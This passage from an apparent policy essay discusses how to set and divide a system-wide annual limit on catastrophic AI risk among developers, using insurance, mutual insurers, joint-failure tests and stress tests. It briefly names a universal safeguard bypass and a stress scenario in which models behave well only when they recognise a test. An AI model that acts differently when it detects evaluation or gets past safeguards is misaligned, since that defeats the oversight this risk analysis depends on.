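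But the surcharge would do harm if a single failure were enough for a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each have a 0.02% risk from their own methods, and a shared safeguard would halve it. In the worst case, all of the remaining 0.01% is shared. The surcharge would count each developer's 0.01% as 0.05%, more than the original 0.02%, so the developers may not use the safeguard, even though it would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01%. By the same reasoning, shared risk of this kind would get a discount, since five simultaneous failures do no more damage than one. The regulator should just leave out the surcharge and probably shouldn't offer the discount, because a developer could claim it by overstating how much its failures overlap with everyone else's.

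A regulator would also have to know how much of each developer's risk is shared. It could start with a small charge for things it can check, such as whether a developer uses the same base model or the same supplier's filter as others. This charge would be as crude as the scores that regulators give banks for their size and links to other banks.

### What insurers can contribute

Insurers also care about simultaneous failures, because an insurer that can easily pay for one customer's accident may go bankrupt if a single cause produces claims from thousands. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

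*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes several ways that one problem could affect many businesses at once. More than 80% of AI deployments rely on three companies' models, and three cloud providers supply roughly 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on, so a flaw or outage at any of these companies could have widespread effects. A trick that gets past every model's safeguards could too, as could a court ruling that suddenly makes AI companies liable for more. Agents from different businesses might also set off a chain of bad decisions, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. However, developers replace much of their technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread than in a slower industry.

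The paper suggests including accumulation risk in the price of insurance. In simplified form:

premium = expected loss × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a business has an expected loss of $100,000 a year and the insurer wants a 10% profit margin. A loading of 1.3 would raise the premium from about $111,000 to about $144,000. A lower loading could reward businesses that rely on less common models. Nobody yet has a good way to calculate the loading, and insurers mostly avoid the problem by refusing to cover failures at the companies that supply the models and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars.

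Policies of that size don't cover catastrophes. For those, the paper proposes a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that the developers would own and use to insure each other. The American nuclear industry has one. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) argues that such an insurer would enforce standards, review incidents at member companies and pool money for safety research, because every member would help pay for another's accident.

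A mutual insurer covering several AI developers couldn't ignore the correlation between their accidents, as a company judging only its own models can. For example, it might cover five developers, each with a 1% yearly risk of an accident that costs $10 billion. The expected cost is $500 million a year, or $100 million per member, whatever the correlation. If the mutual holds $10 billion, it can pay for one accident but not two. The chance that it can't cover a year's claims is 0.098% if the accidents are independent and 1% if they always happen together. Its managers would have to work out which figure was closer to the truth, and they would have the members' data and a financial reason to do so.

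Still, a premium doesn't cap risk, because a developer that could afford it could go on running the risk unless the law required cover and the mutual refused to provide it. A mutual run by the developers might also be lenient with its largest members or keep new competitors out. Some harms are too large for anyone to insure. Direct health losses from COVID-19, for example, exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone. The paper therefore expects governments to back the insurers. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain if the market for AI insurance grew, so the paper's optimism about that market deserves some caution.

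Insurers can also make a disaster worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they stopped covering terrorism. This grounded planes, because airlines needed the cover, and halted large building projects, because lenders needed it. A serious accident at one AI developer could similarly leave every business that uses AI without insurance.

### How could anyone estimate the total?

A regulator could begin by mapping what developers and their customers share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends tracking how many AI agents rely on the same model providers, cloud companies, software tools and data sources, which nobody does systematically. The map should also cover shared training data, safety tests and safeguards, because a catastrophe would probably start there. It would show where simultaneous failures could come from but not how likely they are, and it would miss flaws that developers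 share without knowing it.

Joint-failure tests could find some of those. Suppose an evaluator tries the same 1,000 attacks on all five developers' safeguards, and each developer stops 99% of them. If the failures are independent, only about one attack should get past two or more developers. If eight do, the safeguards share weaknesses, and the evaluator can study those eight attacks to see why. If the same organisation worked inside several companies, the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could run such tests well and also compare near misses across companies, which no developer can do alone.

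But the test gives a correlation for ordinary attacks, and lenders learned that such a correlation can reveal little about extreme losses. A common-shock stress test addresses these losses more directly. The regulator describes one event that would affect every developer, such as the discovery that models behave well only when they recognise a test. It then asks each developer how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened, and estimates how likely the event is.

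Say the event has a 2% chance of happening in a year. If it happens, two developers estimate their own risk at 10%, two at 5% and one at 1%. Assuming that they would then fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 27.6%

Multiplying by the 2% chance of the event gives about 0.55% a year, more than five times the 0.1% target. The regulator could therefore act on this scenario without estimating anything else. But good results in every scenario wouldn't show that the target had been met, because the real danger might be one that nobody had thought of.

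Insurers do something similar for hurricanes and cyberattacks. They define an event, work out how losses would spread, and estimate the worst loss they should expect once in 100 or 250 years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that risk-modelling firms do this for AI. Governments can encourage this work. The US Federal Insurance Office already picks a terrorist attack each year for insurers to model, and could pick one that involves AI. But a 1-in-250-year loss is four times as likely as an event with a 0.1% yearly chance, so insurers' usual methods don't cover the rarest disasters.

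Financial markets could provide another estimate of the risk. A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return but takes their money if a specified disaster happens, so its price partly reflects how likely they think the disaster is. But developers know much more about the risk than investors do, so the price will be a poor guide until outsiders can inspect the companies properly.

### Can a target work without reliable estimates?

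No plausible safety record could prove that a developer had met a yearly risk limit of 0.02%. If five developers each went ten years without a catastrophe, they would have a combined record of 50 developer-years. Even if those years were independent, the record would only rule out a yearly risk above about 6% with 95% confidence, which is 300 times the limit. To rule out a risk above 0.02%, regulators would need about 15,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

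Many experts share this concern. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. They agreed even more strongly, with an average score of 1.54, that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. In a separate public consultation, one person wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine" probability.

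The objection that nobody can measure the risk applies to limits on single developers as well. Confirming a 1% limit would take about 300 developer-years, or 60 years for five companies. Anyone who rejects a system-wide target for this reason should also reject every other risk threshold. Most safety frameworks do largely avoid risk thresholds and use capability thresholds instead. But whoever decides how strict a capability threshold should be is still assuming some acceptable level of risk, even if nobody writes it down.

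A target can help even if estimates are very rough. If experts put a developer's risk anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the whole range is above the 0.02% target, and the regulator knows that the developer isn't safe enough. If the range runs from 0.001% to 1%, the regulator can't tell whether the developer meets the target and has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. It would be better to use the target to set rules on abilities and safeguards, as Campos and colleagues suggest, and have outsiders check those. The regulator shouldn't ask each company to certify that its risk is below 0.02%, since companies would produce that number just because they had to.

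### Published weights and foreign developers

If a developer publishes a model's weights, its share has to cover everything that other people might do with the model. If publication would add 0.05% a year to the risk, it would use up two and a half shares every year for as long as the model remained dangerous. A regulator would have to refuse to allow publication or require the developer to remove the dangerous ability first.

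It can't do anything about dangerous models that people have already downloaded, but it can subtract their risk from the total before dividing the rest among developers. If those models account for 0.04% a year, only 0.06% is left, and each of five developers gets 0.012%. The developers would probably call this unfair, since they would be making up for someone else's decision. The alternative is to treat the published models as part of the background and accept a higher total. In the survey, participants from the private sector tended to disagree that open models should have separate thresholds (average −0.42), while other participants tended to agree (average 0.52).

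Foreign developers are a bigger difficulty, because just one with a 1% risk would break the 0.1% target. The scheme could still be worthwhile. If six developers each run an independent 1% risk, the total is 5.9%. If the five inside the scheme each cut theirs to 0.02%, the total falls to 1.1%, which is above the target but far below the original risk. This assumes that the foreign developer doesn't become more dangerous when the others slow down. For misuse, it also assumes that criminals can't simply switch to the foreign developer's model. If they can, stricter limits at home will achieve much less.

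A scheme could also set one target for the developers under a government's control and publish a separate estimate of the risk from everyone else, so that the domestic limit isn't mistaken for the total. Reducing the risk from foreign developers would take an agreement with other countries. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline is far from a shared limit, but reports from both countries would help show which failures their developers have in common.

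### Would competition law get in the way?

Competing companies that agree to slow down or hold back products may break competition law, which is meant to prevent such deals. Amodei accepts that some of the most important coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

The difficulty is smaller if the regulator sets the target and divides it among the companies, because each company then follows a rule instead of making a deal with its competitors. Sharing accident data may also be easier than it looks. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, American insurers can already pool their claims data under a federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, and the main obstacle is that each wants to keep its data to itself. AI developers would probably feel the same about their safety data, so a regulator might have to collect it and publish only the combined results.

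### Why not just set a strict limit for each developer?

A government could require every developer to keep its risk below 0.02% a year instead of setting a system-wide target. If there are five developers and one failure is enough for a catastrophe, this gives the same protection. It is also simpler, because no developer's limit depends on what its competitors do.

But the government would need a reason to choose 0.02% instead of 1%. The obvious way is to decide on an acceptable total and divide it by the expected number of developers, as aviation regulators did when they assumed 100 ways for an aircraft to fail. A strict limit on each developer would then be a system-wide target in practice, but nobody would be responsible for noticing when the number of developers changed. With 20 developers at 0.02% each, the total could reach 0.4%.

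A strict limit also leaves out the danger from combining models, and it doesn't distinguish five developers that fail separately from five that fail together. These gaps are smaller than the one between 1% and 0.02%. A government that could enforce only one thing should probably start with strict limits, and use joint tests and shared incident data to find the risks those limits miss.

### Who should choose the number?

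The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed most strongly opposed letting AI companies alone set thresholds, which got an average score of −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. They also opposed letting companies set thresholds now and governments later (−1.03) and, less strongly, letting governments decide alone (−0.42). They generally preferred to involve several groups. The statement they supported most, with an average of 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

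None of the survey's 98 statements covered a limit on the risk from all developers together. The survey therefore shows whom experts would trust to set thresholds, but not whether they want a system-wide target. Only 116 of the 166 participants completed it, and about 61% of participants lived in the United States, Britain or France, although a catastrophe could affect people in any country.

The choice also needs two kinds of judgement. The public and its representatives should decide how many deaths or how much damage to risk in exchange for the benefits of AI, and people who can test the models should judge whether a given set of safeguards keeps the risk below that level. Today, each developer mostly makes both judgements for itself. Embedded evaluators and outside auditors would take over part of the job of assessing safeguards, but the 2026 proposals mostly leave open who should decide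 how much risk to accept.
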